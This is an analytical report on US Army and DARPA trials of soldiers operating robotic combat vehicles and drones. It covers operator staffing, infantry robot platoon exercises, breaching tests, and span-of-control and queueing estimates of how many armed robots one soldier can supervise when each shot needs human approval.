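| After July 2024 | 4 | 3 | 15, if each vehicle carried five | 3.75 |

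An Army colonel described the ratio in some units as "two Soldiers to one robot", in a release published by DVIDS. That ratio fits the pair of soldiers operating each robot but leaves out the driver of the control vehicle, who is just as exposed to enemy fire and is needed there only because of the robots.

It is less clear why two vehicles were too few. Brig Gen Chad Chalfont, who commanded the Army's armor school, said the platoon needed the third to operate effectively and to work across different radio networks. The platoon was also learning to communicate among its own vehicles while reporting to its company commander. So it may have had enough people to drive and shoot but too few to handle communications and command. Gunnery at Fort Carson would not have exposed this shortage, because a crew on a firing range doesn't have to report an enemy's movements to a company commander.

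The two explanations imply different remedies. Better self-driving would let one soldier run more robots, but it would do little for a platoon leader trying to follow several radio networks at once. The Army published no workload scores or reaction times from the exercise, and it did not publish a comparison of the platoon's performance with two vehicles and with three. The finding deserves weight because it is the judgement of experienced soldiers, but it comes from one exercise, and another unit might reach a different number.

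The result was awkward for an army that wanted robots to meet the enemy first, because the robots' short range meant that any extra control vehicle would also have to be near the front. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much safer soldiers are sitting a kilometre behind a robot than doing its job themselves, which none of the trials measured.

### Thirteen soldiers in a simulation

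A more recent Army Research Laboratory study, dated 30 September 2026, offers evidence on whether soldiers can manage the work. According to Military Times, 13 soldiers spent two weeks in a simulation, fighting an enemy force that other people controlled. They had one control vehicle, two robotic combat vehicles, an aircraft of the type the Army wants as a replacement for its helicopters, and a shared supply of small drones they could launch. The soldiers adapted quickly and found effective ways to coordinate. Their self-reported workload stayed stable as the missions became more complex.

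This is encouraging, especially since the cavalry unit had found the same ratio of one control vehicle for two robots inadequate two years earlier. But this formation had half as many robots and an aircraft that could take over some of the searching. A simulation also lacks much of what made the work at Fort Carson hard, such as the risk of rolling a real vehicle over.

Soldiers' own ratings of their workload are useful for some purposes, because soldiers know whether they felt rushed or overwhelmed, while an outside observer may see only a person looking calmly at a screen. A sharp rise in the ratings would have been a good reason to stop adding tasks, since soldiers who feel overloaded in a simulation are unlikely to do better under fire.

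A steady workload is harder to interpret. The soldiers practised for two weeks while the missions grew harder, so greater skill may have offset the extra difficulty. That would be good news, but only for soldiers with similar practice. They could also have kept their workload steady by doing less of the job. An operator who stops checking one robot's video when a second needs attention may feel no busier than before, although nobody is watching the first screen for the enemy.

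Averages can also hide an overloaded individual. Suppose all 13 soldiers rate their workload at 50 out of 100 in an easy mission. In a harder one, the rating from the soldier who assigns the drones rises to 90 and the other twelve ratings each drop by a little over 3 points. The average is still 50, but the formation now depends on one person who is close to the limit. End-of-mission ratings can also understate the workload in the worst minute, which may be when somebody has to decide whether to fire.

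In another Army experiment, reported in *Warfighter Systems Integration of Robotic Combat Vehicle Controllers* (Cheng, 2025), 20 soldiers tried different hand controllers for driving a robotic vehicle and firing its gun. For gunnery, they liked one controller best but hit all 20 targets sooner with another. They fired about the same number of rounds with each, so the faster times did not come from firing more. If the Army had relied on the soldiers' preferences alone, it would have chosen the slower controller. However, Cheng asked about preference, not workload, and the targets were stationary and appeared one at a time.

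Researchers would need performance measures as well as workload ratings to find out whether 13 soldiers had attention to spare. They could record how long each soldier took to respond to a new contact and how many targets went unnoticed. They could also give everyone a small extra task, such as answering radio calls, and see whether the answers slowed as the mission became more complex. If the workload rating stayed flat, steady response times would be strong evidence that the formation was coping, while slowing responses would mean that the soldiers had stopped noticing how much they were missing.

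Military Times does not give performance figures of this kind. It also cautions that the study tested one formation under defined conditions and did not show that a whole brigade could manoeuvre with autonomous vehicles. A separate study from the laboratory, on autonomous reconnaissance, listed cognitive load, trust, communications and shared understanding among the subjects that need more research.

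### The end of the programme

By the time of that simulation, the Army had ended the programme that produced the robots. It had first planned three sizes of robotic combat vehicle, then settled on one. Four teams shared $24.7 million for the first phase of the contest to build it, according to Breaking Defense (2025). In March 2025 industry sources said the American manufacturer Textron had won with its Ripsaw M3.

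The Army never awarded the contract. On 1 May 2025 Maj Gen Glenn Dean, who ran the Army's ground combat vehicle programmes, told his staff that the vehicle "will stop development". Breaking Defense's *Army to cancel planned Robotic Combat Vehicle award, pause howitzer competition* quotes an Army source who objected to choosing a single supplier and paying almost $3 million per vehicle. Army leaders had also listed the programme as a possible cut when the Pentagon told them to move 8% of their budget to higher priorities.

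None of these reasons concerns the crews, so the cancellation is poor evidence that soldiers and armed robots can't work together. The weak driving software may still have counted against the vehicle, since $3 million is a lot to pay for a robot that takes two people to operate. Later that month, the Congressional Research Service judged that the Army was switching to a cheaper approach and had not given up on such vehicles.

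Some members of Congress wanted to keep the original. Senator Susan Collins called the decision "terribly unfair and a real mistake", Defense Daily reported. In July 2025 the Senate Armed Services Committee included $19 million for six more vehicles in its version of the annual defence bill, according to *Senate authorizers still want the Army to buy six RCVs next year* (Minadeo, 2025). The US Marine Corps acquired two Ripsaw M3s for experiments, FW Mag reported in *Textron to deliver two RIPSAW M3 UGVs to US Marines*.

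In August 2025 the Army asked companies about a cheaper successor, the Unmanned Ground Commercial Robotic Vehicle. Defense Daily's *Army Pursuing New Unmanned Ground Commercial Robotic Vehicle Effort* says the Army wanted prototypes for a limited assessment before deciding on production. Each vehicle could cost no more than $650,000, according to IDGA's *From RCV to UGCRV the Army Resets Its Unmanned Ground Strategy*, published by a company that runs defence conferences.

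At that price, the Army could buy four of the new vehicles for less than one Ripsaw would have cost. At the cavalry unit's eventual 2024 staffing levels, those four could need 15 soldiers and three control vehicles. Cheaper robots therefore make the shortage of operators worse unless one person can run several. In September 2026, two retired Army leaders, Dave Rowland and Brian Hester, called that ability essential for a whole brigade.

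Meanwhile, the Army has kept expanding its plans. In July 2026 it picked four companies to build prototypes that clear minefields and obstacles under fire, with an assessment due in early 2027. On 1 October the acting Army secretary ordered the creation of a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command. The command's priorities for purchase and fielding by fiscal year 2028 include combat vehicles and the pairing of crewed with uncrewed systems. The robotic combat vehicle that the Army cancelled was due to reach its first unit that same fiscal year.

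## The US Army's infantry robot platoon

In September 2023 the Army began testing robots with infantry who fight on foot. It gave the job to Company A of the 1st Battalion, 29th Infantry Regiment, at Fort Moore in Georgia, the only Army unit dedicated to experiments. The company formed a platoon of 18 infantry soldiers to send drones, armed ground robots and robot dogs ahead of ordinary rifle platoons, so that machines would meet the enemy first.

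The fullest account is Young and Winstead's *Human-Machine Integration* (2025), published in the Army's own magazine, *Infantry*. It discusses several problems frankly but gives no hit rates, reaction times or casualty counts. Most of the other evidence comes from Army press releases and from reporters who watched demonstrations. This evidence is much clearer about how the Army divided the work between soldiers and robots than about how well that division worked.

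### Eighteen soldiers and their machines

| Part of the platoon | Soldiers | Main machines |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | 4 | None of its own in the trials |
| Air section | 5 | One surveillance drone, one armed drone, loitering munitions |
| Ground section | 9 | Three armed robots, two robot dogs, two small drones |

The armed robots were load carriers that the Army had fitted with cameras and remotely operated machine guns. Each needed two soldiers, an operator and a team leader who also fired the gun. Two of the three teams had a third soldier to control an unarmed robot dog that scouted ahead. Including the staff sergeant in charge, there were nine people for five ground robots.

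Even nine people couldn't use all of the ground section's equipment. Nobody was assigned solely to fly its two small drones, so a robot dog's operator flew one when the dog was idle. The drones checked ground that the armed robots couldn't see. Young and Winstead note that these flights would be unnecessary if the armed robots could drive with their camera masts and tethered drones raised.

The robots took on some of the danger, but they didn't take over any of the riflemen's jobs because rifle platoons still had to assault the objective. Alexander Miller, the technology adviser to the Army's chief of staff, told Defense News that the Army was asking how robots could help "without taking a single rifleman off" the line to control them. The robot platoon used 18 infantry soldiers, including the leaders and drivers. That may be worthwhile if it saves lives in the assault, but the Army would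 need more soldiers or have fewer for other work.

Young and Winstead say the staffing depended on who and what was available, and they describe it as the minimum thought to be effective. It therefore doesn't show how many soldiers such robots will always need.

Soldiers the Army surveyed at human-machine events also expected to control the systems by hand. Mezzacappa reports that they preferred joysticks and console-style controllers, and doubted that voice commands would work in the chaos of battle. They mostly wanted autonomous weapons held at company level or higher, where experienced leaders could oversee them and lend them to platoons. The Army similarly proposes a specialist platoon in each infantry battalion to support the rifle companies.

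### The order of an attack

The platoon attacks in layers, with drones farthest forward, ground robots behind them and soldiers at the back. Its leader decides where all the machines go and tries to keep the layers from running into each other.

The air section stops to launch its surveillance drone, then can drive on while a "hunter" team controls the drone and watches the route and the objective. When the hunter team finds a target, a "killer" team gives the battalion or company commander two more ways to attack it. One is a drone that drops up to four munitions, each about as powerful as an 81 mm mortar round. The other is a loitering munition, which circles until it dives into a target and explodes. The hunter team then assesses the damage.

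The armed robots come next. The ground section's leader controls their fire as the leader of a machine-gun squad would, setting the rate and making sure the guns keep the defenders under continuous fire. The riflemen then assault under that cover, and their own leaders control their fire. If they have to clear a building, the dogs' operators go in with the first squad and send the dogs to look behind walls or up stairs.

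General James Rainey, who led Army Futures Command, had promised that people would keep "ethical decision-making in combat", according to C4ISRNET (2023). "We're never going to offload that on a robot," he said. The platoon's machine guns met that standard because a gunner fired each one remotely. Young and Winstead write that the Army was still working out its policy on the authority to use armed drones in units this small, since the drones are partly aircraft and partly artillery.

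The platoon also provides little evidence about whether people catch a machine's mistakes. Young and Winstead describe soldiers searching video and controlling weapons, with no software recommending targets, so operators had no advice to overrule.

In March 2024 the platoon joined Project Convergence Capstone 4, part of a series of large Army technology experiments. Murch (2024), in *Transforming DOD*, reports that the event involved more than 4,000 people and 200 technologies. The Defense News reporter watched an attack on a desert village at Fort Irwin, California. Two surveillance drones scanned the village, then an eight-rotor drone dropped three mortar rounds on a roof and scattered small rolling robots. Armed robots fired to cover the troops moving in, and a robot dog walked out of a cloud of smoke.

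Young and Winstead say the air section had "tremendous success" in exercises, destroying whole platoons and armoured vehicles before any soldier fired. Losses in exercises against live opponents were simulated, so the results depend partly on the rules for deciding what a drone strike destroys. They don't say how many strikes failed or how often an attack without robots would have done as well.

### Riflemen who fired too early

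The plan requires the riflemen to wait until the ground robots have absorbed the first contact, but Young and Winstead report that soldiers in the lead rifle platoon would often engage too early. The robots then couldn't weaken the defence for the squads that had to assault it. Early fire can also give away the riflemen's position, exposing them to the danger that the robots are meant to absorb.

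This could happen if the robots were 200 m ahead of the riflemen and an enemy position were 100 m beyond the robots. The riflemen would be 300 m from the enemy, close enough to shoot, and might see a target before a robot's gunner found it on a screen. Infantry also learn to return fire quickly, so holding fire while a machine moves up would feel unnatural, especially to a soldier who can't tell whether its operator has seen the enemy.

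The robot platoon's leader controls the robots but not the riflemen, so the company or battalion commander has to coordinate the two. Young and Winstead want commanders to plan for the overlap. A commander could forbid the riflemen to fire until the robots had engaged or crossed a certain line, with an exception for self-defence. The rule would be simple to state, but the exception might cover many of the cases where soldiers now fire early.

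Soldiers may have been right to take some of the early shots. If a rifleman has a clear shot and the robot is stuck behind a wall, waiting for the robot gives the enemy time to move or fire. To find out whether waiting is better, the Army would have to run the same attack with and without a rule to wait, and compare casualties and the time taken.

In April 2026, a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division practised a breach at Fort Polk, Louisiana, keeping its infantry back until the machines had finished. A breach means opening a path through mines, wire and defended positions. *The US Army goes into the breach — without soldiers* (Sampson, 2026) reports that the Army assumes it could lose half the force assigned to a deliberate breach. *How one US Army brigade is learning to sacrifice robots* (Breaking Defense, 2026) describes drones attacking jammers first, then five waves of five more drones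 striking positions and dropping smoke. Two ground robots then brought up explosives to clear the remaining obstacles before the infantry entered.

In DefenseScoop's *101st Airborne unit put ‘steel’ between soldiers and the breach* (2026), Col Ryan Bell, the brigade's commander, said that every target had been struck by the time the riflemen arrived. He counted 35 drones and a little over 100 lb of explosive, which he said cost less than three artillery barrages. His claim that the breach was "uncontested" is harder to assess than the drone count, because the enemy was simulated and he was judging his own plan.

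Waiting also carries a risk, because riflemen who are far enough back to avoid firing early need time to reach the gap, and surviving defenders can recover or reinforcements can arrive while they move up. Each drone also needed its own operator, so the machines didn't make the attack less dependent on people.

### Links, batteries and heat

When the robots are delayed, the riflemen behind them cannot easily wait. If a ground robot 300 m ahead of a platoon walking at 1 m/s loses its radio link and stops, the platoon reaches it in five minutes. The commander then has to either halt everyone, which gives the enemy time to aim, or let the soldiers pass the robot that was supposed to go first.

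Short radio range was one of the platoon's main limitations. During the 2024 exercise, the ground robots could work farther ahead when a drone relayed their signals. Young and Winstead would like the platoon to have an extra aircraft only to relay signals. But the platoon would have to launch and power another machine, and losing the relay could stop several robots at once.

The Army's own transmissions also caused trouble, because robots, drones and radios can jam one another if nobody coordinates their frequencies. Defense News reports that the Army jammed itself during the 2024 exercise and a friendly drone swarm fell out of the sky. Technicians fixed the problem by turning on a feature that managed the swarm's Wi-Fi routing. Drones also need separate altitudes and time slots to avoid colliding with crewed aircraft, and a team may have to wait for its slot while the ground attack moves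 on.

Batteries limit when the robots can help and add to the soldiers' load. DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026) describes how scouts handled this at Fort Irwin in July 2026, two Project Convergence exercises later, in an exercise that mainly tested a command network. On the first day, the scouts exhausted themselves trying to carry a drone's case and 11 batteries up to an observation post, so they settled on two batteries. The lighter load is easier to carry uphill but allows fewer flights before someone has to fetch more batteries.

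An infantryman from an experimentation unit in Georgia had flown his drone less than half its advertised range of more than 12 miles. Other soldiers also flew short distances, partly because they had to share the airspace. The infantryman's drone overheated if it hovered for long while he searched for a target. When ridges blocked the signal, scouts sometimes carried an antenna uphill to reconnect, though one admitted this could expose them.

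The causes are not always clear. One soldier reported that his drone took up to ten minutes to assemble and pack away, and had a 30-second lag. The manufacturer called the reported lag "suspect" and said operators had received very little training. If the video was 30 seconds old, a vehicle moving at 10 m/s would be 300 m from where it appeared on the screen, and the soldier could not safely fire on it using that video.

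### Project Convergence in 2025

The 2025 exercise was larger and gave robots a more prominent role. *Project Convergence Capstone 5 experiments at NTC* (Enoch and Miller, 2025) reports that it involved more than 6,000 people, including those in a second part held in the Pacific. In three linked missions at Fort Irwin, an airborne division landed, an armoured force joined it to breach defences, and the troops then held the ground they had taken. Enoch and Miller call human-machine formations "crucial" to survival and lethality in the breach.

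They don't give losses with and without the robots, or say how many robots broke down, so the description of the robots as "crucial" rests on the judgement of the exercise's own information office. Defence Industry Europe's *Overland AI showcases autonomous ground breaching capability at Project Convergence Capstone 5* similarly reports a successful demonstration by the company that supplied a robot's driving software. These accounts are good evidence that the Army used robots in a breach, but they only weakly support the claim that the robots improved it.

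Defense One's *Army’s latest networked-warfare experiment ‘took back’ Fort Irwin* reports that ground robots led the charge onto the base once its defences had fallen, although the Army didn't yet have such robots in service. Lt Gen David Hodne, then deputy commander of Army Futures Command, said that each experiment revealed more uses for robots and that the Army still had to work out which gave the best return. The published evidence better supports this more modest conclusion.

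### Breaching trials at Fort Bragg

Combat engineers at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, have been testing one of those uses since late 2022 in a series of trials called the Sandhills Project. Their June 2026 trial focused on securing the data links and networks that autonomous machines need, according to the Army video *20th Engineer Brigade Sandhills Project* (Hernandez, 2026). A larger trial from 17 to 28 August used self-driving Ford pickup trucks. Allums (2026), in *XVIII Airborne Corps Tests Emerging Autonomous Attritable Systems for Today’s Battlefield*, says soldiers drew digital routes and sent the trucks to carry out the breach.

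Soldiers now make some of the driving decisions beforehand and leave the steering to the software. This saves attention during the attack but depends on the route still being good when the truck gets there. Allums doesn't say how often a soldier had to take over, which would best show how much work the software saved.

Most of the Army's account of the August trial consists of claims about future benefits. Allums writes that the machines could reduce risk to soldiers, speed up clearing and keep an attack moving. The Army published this account two days before the trial was due to end and gave no clearance time for either the trucks or a crewed breaching vehicle. Axios' *At Fort Bragg, a jam session for a "new era of warfare"* (2026) provides some independent observation. Its reporter saw one truck place an explosive line charge, felt the blast, and saw another truck's shotgun turret destroy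 two flying targets.

The line charge result is an improvement on the 2024 exercise, where a robot fired one that failed to explode as intended. But one failure and one success with different equipment don't give a failure rate. Calculating the turret's failure rate would require knowing how many targets it missed, as well as the two it destroyed.

The engineers added the turret because small attack drones could wreck a breaching operation, Command Sgt Maj Corey Wilkens told Janes in July. The turret detects drones by sound, tracks them by camera and fires after a person authorises the shot. Military Times took that authorisation as a sign that people remain central to critical decisions, but how central they are depends on how much time they have to decide.

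The turret engages drones between 10 and 100 m away, according to the technology site Tom's Hardware. A drone flying straight at it at 15 m/s crosses those 90 m in 6 seconds. At 30 m/s it takes 3 seconds, and the turret needs part of that to aim and fire. If the microphones pick up the drone well beyond 100 m, the person can start deciding sooner. Otherwise, they may have to authorise the turret before they have seen the drone.

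Allums says the turret shot down drones "within seconds" but doesn't say whether a person approved each shot or switched the turret on for a period. Only approving each shot would put the person in the loop for each drone. The difference matters in a breach because friendly drones may be overhead too, as they were elsewhere on the range that day. Tom's Hardware also notes that there are no public figures for how many drones the turret destroys with one shot, how fast they can fly or how many it can handle in a minute.

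A combined-arms exercise at Fort Irwin this autumn may provide more evidence. The engineers were preparing to join it when Biesecker interviewed two of the officers involved (*Interview with Col. Burges and Col. Monaghan*). An opponent who jams their links and attacks from several directions would test the trucks much harder than a prepared range does.

### Learning to fight alongside machines

None of these trials gave ordinary riflemen long to get used to the robots. *One Team, One Fight* (2025), a study for Army Futures Command by the US research organisation RAND, treats the need for such familiarity as a serious obstacle to pairing soldiers with AI. RAND points out that soldiers in the best small units can recognise each other in the dark by silhouette and walk, and that the best staffs learn their commander's style and needs over time. RAND expects the Army to draw on civilian experience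 with AI, but expects that experience to need a lot of adaptation before it works in units like these.

The robot platoon's experience partly supports this. Its soldiers became proficient with all the equipment in a week and mastered it, including troubleshooting, in about two. Timing between robots and riflemen was still a problem in later exercises. Evidently, the platoon needed skilled operators and also riflemen who knew when to let a robot go first. For the 2024 exercise, the platoon supported units from Kansas and North Carolina, which had their own habits and much less experience with the machines.

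If the problem was a lack of familiarity, the Army should keep the same robot crews with the same rifle platoons for months. A specialist platoon that lends its robots to whichever company needs them makes this harder, though it gives experienced leaders more control. Frequent equipment changes would also interrupt learning, and some of the platoon's drones were stand-ins for models the Army had yet to choose.

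But cohesion can't be the whole answer. The brigade at Fort Polk solved its timing problem by making the infantry wait, which required a clear order more than a close relationship with a robot. In addition, RAND's argument is about AI, but soldiers directly controlled most of this platoon's machines. The early shots are evidence of poor coordination between two groups of soldiers, and the Army might have had the same trouble with a new kind of crewed vehicle.

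According to Shephard Media, the Army planned in 2025 to field its first human-machine platoon in fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. Benjamin Jensen, who studies wargaming at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told Defense News in 2024 that he was optimistic about such units but expected them to take longer than the Army thought. He said entirely new formations often take years to build outside a major war, even when the engineering already works.

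## One person supervising many robots

The Army's current units need roughly two to four soldiers for each armed ground robot, so adding robots requires more operators. Retired Army leaders Dave Rowland and Brian Hester want one soldier to run several vehicles and expect this to happen in stages, according to Military Times' *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (2026). Soldiers would first operate single machines, then supervise several, then coordinate mixed teams of crewed and uncrewed vehicles. Eventually they would command whole autonomous formations by setting goals and leaving the details to the machines.

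How many robots one person can supervise depends on how long each robot can work alone and how much attention it needs when it can't. Self-driving software lets robots work alone for longer, but it doesn't shorten the time a person needs to decide whether to shoot. The evidence includes a simple formula, a student experiment, a field study of a large swarm, a tabletop wargame and a recent demonstration with no published performance figures. Nobody has measured how many armed robots one soldier can supervise in combat.

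### The span-of-control formula

Robotics researchers estimate the span of control from two times. Neglect time is how long a robot can work usefully without attention. Interaction time is how long a person needs to get it working again, including the time to understand what has happened and give a new instruction. The formula is:

span of control = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose each robot runs untended for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention. While one robot runs, the soldier can help 60 ÷ 15 = 4 others and return just as the first needs help again. The span of control is therefore five robots, including the first.

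Doubling the neglect time to 120 seconds raises the span to nine robots, as does halving the interaction time to 7.5 seconds. If the soldier needs an extra 5 seconds to remember what each robot was doing, the interaction time rises from 15 to 20 seconds and the span drops to four.

Soldiers can also spend time on robots that don't need help. Breaking Defense's *Let Your Robots Off The Leash* (2020) describes experiments in which soldiers tried to micromanage their drones and ground robots, slowing their own reactions and restricting their tactics. If a soldier interrupts each robot after 30 seconds although it could run for 60, the number of robots the soldier can supervise drops from five to three. Intervening early can be justified if the robot is unreliable. The operators at Fort Carson who drove by hand had good reasons to doubt the self-driving software, and a robot that goes wrong without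 reporting it can't be left alone for as long as its designers think.

### When several robots need help at once

The formula assumes that robots need help one at a time, at regular intervals. In the example, five robots each need 15 seconds of attention in every 75-second cycle, which leaves the soldier no time to listen to the radio or look out for the enemy.

Jamming can shorten the neglect time and lengthen the interaction time. Suppose robots stop when they lose their link, which halves the neglect time to 30 seconds, and the soldier has to restore the link before giving an instruction, which doubles the interaction time to 30 seconds. The span becomes 30 ÷ 30 + 1 = 2, so a soldier who was managing five robots now has three too many, probably during an enemy attack.

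Jamming also tends to stop robots together. If all five stop at once and each still needs 15 seconds of the soldier's attention, the last one waits a minute before the soldier starts on it. The average neglect and interaction times may barely change over a long mission, so the formula could still give five robots.

Robots wait even without jamming, because some problems take longer than others and some robots need help sooner. The table comes from a standard queueing model in which robots still run for an average of 60 seconds and need an average of 15 seconds of help, but individual times vary randomly.

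| Robots | Share of time the soldier is busy | Average wait for help | Robots running at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 7 seconds | 2.2 |
| 5 | 80% | 19 seconds | 3.2 |
| 8 | 97% | 49 seconds | 3.9 |

Four of the five robots would be running at any moment if the timing were perfect, but with random timing the average is only 3.2, even though the soldier has nothing to do for a fifth of the time. Adding three more robots raises that average by less than one and leaves the soldier almost no time to think.

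A low average workload can be misleading, because several robots may need help at once. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a study of robots learning tasks such as handling a test tube, estimated how many robots one person could look after. On the test-tube task, a robot needed 42 seconds of help during a run of 1,365 seconds. Ten such robots would occupy one person for 10 × 42 ÷ 1,365 = 31% of the time. The researchers calculated this from runs with a single robot, and they caution that the average can't be used to work out how many alerts could arrive at once or how long a robot could wait. They suggest staggering the robots' work so that fewer need help at the same time. This is possible in a laboratory, but a platoon can't control the timing of an enemy attack.

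A person's capacity may also change during a mission. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) cites research on how earlier workload affects later performance, including a study that found moving between low and high workload can improve multitasking. A sudden increase in workload therefore isn't always harmful. Assuming a fixed interaction time leaves out such effects.

### What self-driving does for the operator

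Chen, Drexler and colleagues, in *Operator Workload and Heart-Rate Variability During a Simulated Reconnaissance Mission* (2008), tested how demanding remote driving is for an operator. Sixty-four students from a Florida university and West Point each ran one simulated ground robot through four missions in a town. They drove it with a joystick in two missions, and in the other two it followed a planned route by itself and paused at four checkpoints. The students had to find enemy soldiers, mark them on a map and write a short report on each.

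Participants in one experiment understood the situation better and reported less workload when the robot drove itself. However, they found about 87% of the targets at the checkpoints either way, based on a simple average of the published figures. They might have used the attention they saved to supervise a second robot, but nobody had one.

Among students who also had to listen for their call sign in a stream of radio messages, software that scanned the checkpoint and listed possible targets raised the share of targets they found from about 82% to 90%. It made little difference for students without the radio task. This is plausible, since people with attention to spare can search for themselves. The result suggests that detection software becomes more useful as a soldier takes on more robots, provided its false alarms don't use up the time it saves.

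The best arrangement also varied by person. Students who rated themselves as good at controlling their attention detected more threats along the route when they drove the robot remotely, while those who rated themselves lower did better when it drove itself. An army that assigned every operator the same number of robots would overload some and underuse others.

### A hundred robots in an urban exercise

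DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, tested much larger numbers of robots in a programme called OFFSET (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics). Teams sent mixed swarms of small, cheap drones and ground vehicles into Army urban training sites. Julie Adams, a roboticist at Oregon State University, and her colleagues studied one team's swarm commander during the final exercise. They concluded in *Can a single human supervise a swarm of 100 heterogeneous robots?* that one person can supervise a swarm of that size.

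The commander chose a tactic, such as watching a building, and software worked out what each vehicle should do. Adams and her colleagues estimated the commander's workload from wearable sensor data, using an algorithm that combined five components, including mental, visual and physical demands. The estimate often exceeded the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time. The commander still completed the missions, often in difficult weather.

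The sensors could detect short peaks in workload that end-of-mission ratings miss, but they estimated overload rather than counting mistakes. A few minutes of overload may be harmless while drones map a street, but much more serious if someone has to decide then whether to fire. OFFSET's vehicles carried no live weapons. The commander was also on the team that developed the system, so an ordinary soldier might reach the overload threshold sooner.

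The result fits the formula because the commander was supervising groups. If 100 robots work in five groups of 20, and each group can run for 60 seconds before needing 15 seconds of attention, one person can in theory direct them all. This no longer works when robots within a group have different problems. If one drone has a flat battery, another has lost its link and a ground vehicle is stuck on a kerb, the commander has three jobs, even if the machines are all in the same group.

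Another OFFSET team gave such jobs to a specialist. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes five roles that the team developed over five large field experiments. The swarm commander followed the situation on a screen but didn't directly command the swarm. An operator turned the mission plan into tactics for the robots, and a "swarm health engineer" watched the network and the condition of individual robots. The operator could ask the engineer to investigate errors or take command of a single robot. The other two roles were field operations officer and support staff.

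This looks a lot like the Army's experience with robotic combat vehicles, where the platoon needed people for communications and command as well as driving and shooting. A claim that one person can run 100 robots is of little use to an army unless it also knows how many other people are needed to keep those robots working.

### RAND's tabletop battle

Armies can use wargames to explore tactics for robots that don't yet exist. Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) adapted a commercial tabletop game for RAND in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*. They changed the rules and combat statistics to add remotely operated vehicles, fully autonomous vehicles, and vehicles whose crews had AI to help them follow the situation. Players then fought company-sized battles between American and Russian forces.

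According to RAND's summary, the game's rules covered the vehicles' weaknesses as well as their strengths, including the effects of jamming. Jamming matters when comparing remote and autonomous vehicles because only an autonomous one may be able to continue after losing its control link. Players who know this can try different tactics, such as spreading out the control vehicles or attacking the enemy's jammers first.

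However, a tabletop game can't show how well such vehicles would really perform, only how players use them. In the 2025 journal version of the study, Tarraf and colleagues call the AI capabilities "postulated", meaning that the researchers assumed them. If the rules make jamming stop a remotely operated vehicle but not an autonomous one, the autonomous vehicle will do better under jamming in the game, whether or not a real one would. According to RAND's summary, future work could make both the play and the AI systems more realistic.

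A tabletop game is a poor way to measure span of control. A player moves one piece at a time, with the whole board in view, and the opponent waits for the turn to end. No player has to help one robot while four others need attention. The designers could limit how many remotely operated vehicles a player moves each turn, but they would have to get that limit from another source, such as an experiment with real operators.

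Software failures are also hard to represent in a wargame. Designers can use dice to decide whether an autonomous vehicle misses a target, but only if they have thought of that failure and given it a probability. They would have found it hard to anticipate a failure like the one at Fort Carson, where robots couldn't tell a shallow puddle from a deep one.

### Four vehicles at Fort Knox

On 15 October 2026, DARPA tested four armed-vehicle prototypes on a range at Fort Knox, Kentucky, in a search for targets followed by a simulated attack. The prototypes came from RACER, a programme to build software that can drive off-road at least as fast as a person. According to DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026), Army engineers had already used a heavy RACER vehicle in a breaching demonstration at Fort Hood, Texas, in October 2025.

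*Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* (Campbell and Slayton, 2026) reports that US European Command asked for the demonstration at Fort Knox, where the terrain is similar to parts of Europe. The command wanted to know whether autonomous vehicles could go ahead of American troops to find enemy forces.

The operator received a simulated tip about a threat, along with satellite images, and sent the vehicles to the area. Okdiario's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox*, a Spanish news report based on the Army's account, says the operator only had to mark a grid over passable ground. The vehicles then used their own sensors to find a way through.

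One vehicle climbed a hill while the other three waited. Halfway up, it detected a possible target and stopped for orders. Two more vehicles came forward to cover it, and a simulated rocket hit a target about 300 yards away. The fourth then moved up to assess the result. Three of the vehicles carried drones, which could have taken a closer look or attacked from the air.

In Pentagon tests, autonomous robots moved, detected objects and tracked them without a person directing each action. An operator had to approve any attack. Jason Gregory, a technical adviser at DARPA, said "they don't pull the trigger until a human says pull the trigger", according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*.

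Each detection reached the operator as a cropped image of what the robot had seen. A small image is quick to send and check, but cropping can remove useful context, such as a friendly vehicle beside a man with a rifle. An operator who wants a wider view has to ask for it, which takes more time and requires a reason to suspect that the crop left something out.

It is hard to tell how many people the four vehicles needed. An Army photo caption describes one operator supervising all four, while Okdiario reports that several operators watched their movements and communications from a room. Both could be true if one person gave the orders and the others helped. Extra people would have been sensible, since the Army called this the first complete test of the system, from satellite image to action on the ground. If others did help, the trial isn't evidence that one soldier could manage four vehicles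 alone.

The Army has published no data on hits, misses or response times. The operator approved a shot in a demonstration arranged around a simulated target, which provides little evidence of how the system would handle a farmer's tractor or several real targets at once.

DARPA planned another trial with serving soldiers for December 2026, and no results from it are public. Gregory said soldiers make the best evaluators because they give honest opinions. Their opinions would be useful, but the number of vehicles one person can supervise depends on figures soldiers may not notice while they work, such as how often each vehicle sends an alert and how long it waits for an answer.

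### How approval of fire becomes the queue

A soldier can supervise more robots when they drive themselves, because each one runs longer without help. More robots can search more ground, but they also send more possible targets to the same person. At Fort Knox, the lead vehicle stopped when it detected something, so even a robot that never needed help with driving would have needed a person's attention.

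Suppose each robot reports one possible target every five minutes, and a soldier takes 20 seconds to look at the image, check for friendly troops, and approve or reject a shot. Each request for driving help still takes 15 seconds. The table shows how many robots one soldier could handle with perfect timing and no other work.

| Driving time between requests for help | Robots, counting driving help only | Robots, counting target checks too |
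|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 5 | 3 |
| 10 minutes | 41 | 10 |
| 20 minutes | 81 | 12 |
| The robot never needs driving help | No limit | 15 |

Better self-driving helps a lot at first. If each robot can drive itself for ten minutes instead of one, the soldier can supervise ten robots instead of three. Doubling that time to 20 minutes adds only two more. Even with perfect self-driving, the soldier can't supervise more than 15, because each robot needs 20 seconds of checking every five minutes, and 15 robots take up all 300 seconds.

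These limits are optimistic, since targets are likely to appear in groups. If four robots each spot a different vehicle in the same enemy column, four images may arrive almost together. At 20 seconds each, the soldier makes the last decision after 80 seconds, and by then a vehicle moving at 10 m/s has travelled 800 m. A robot stuck in mud can usually wait that long, but an enemy vehicle may have escaped, opened fire or driven among civilians.

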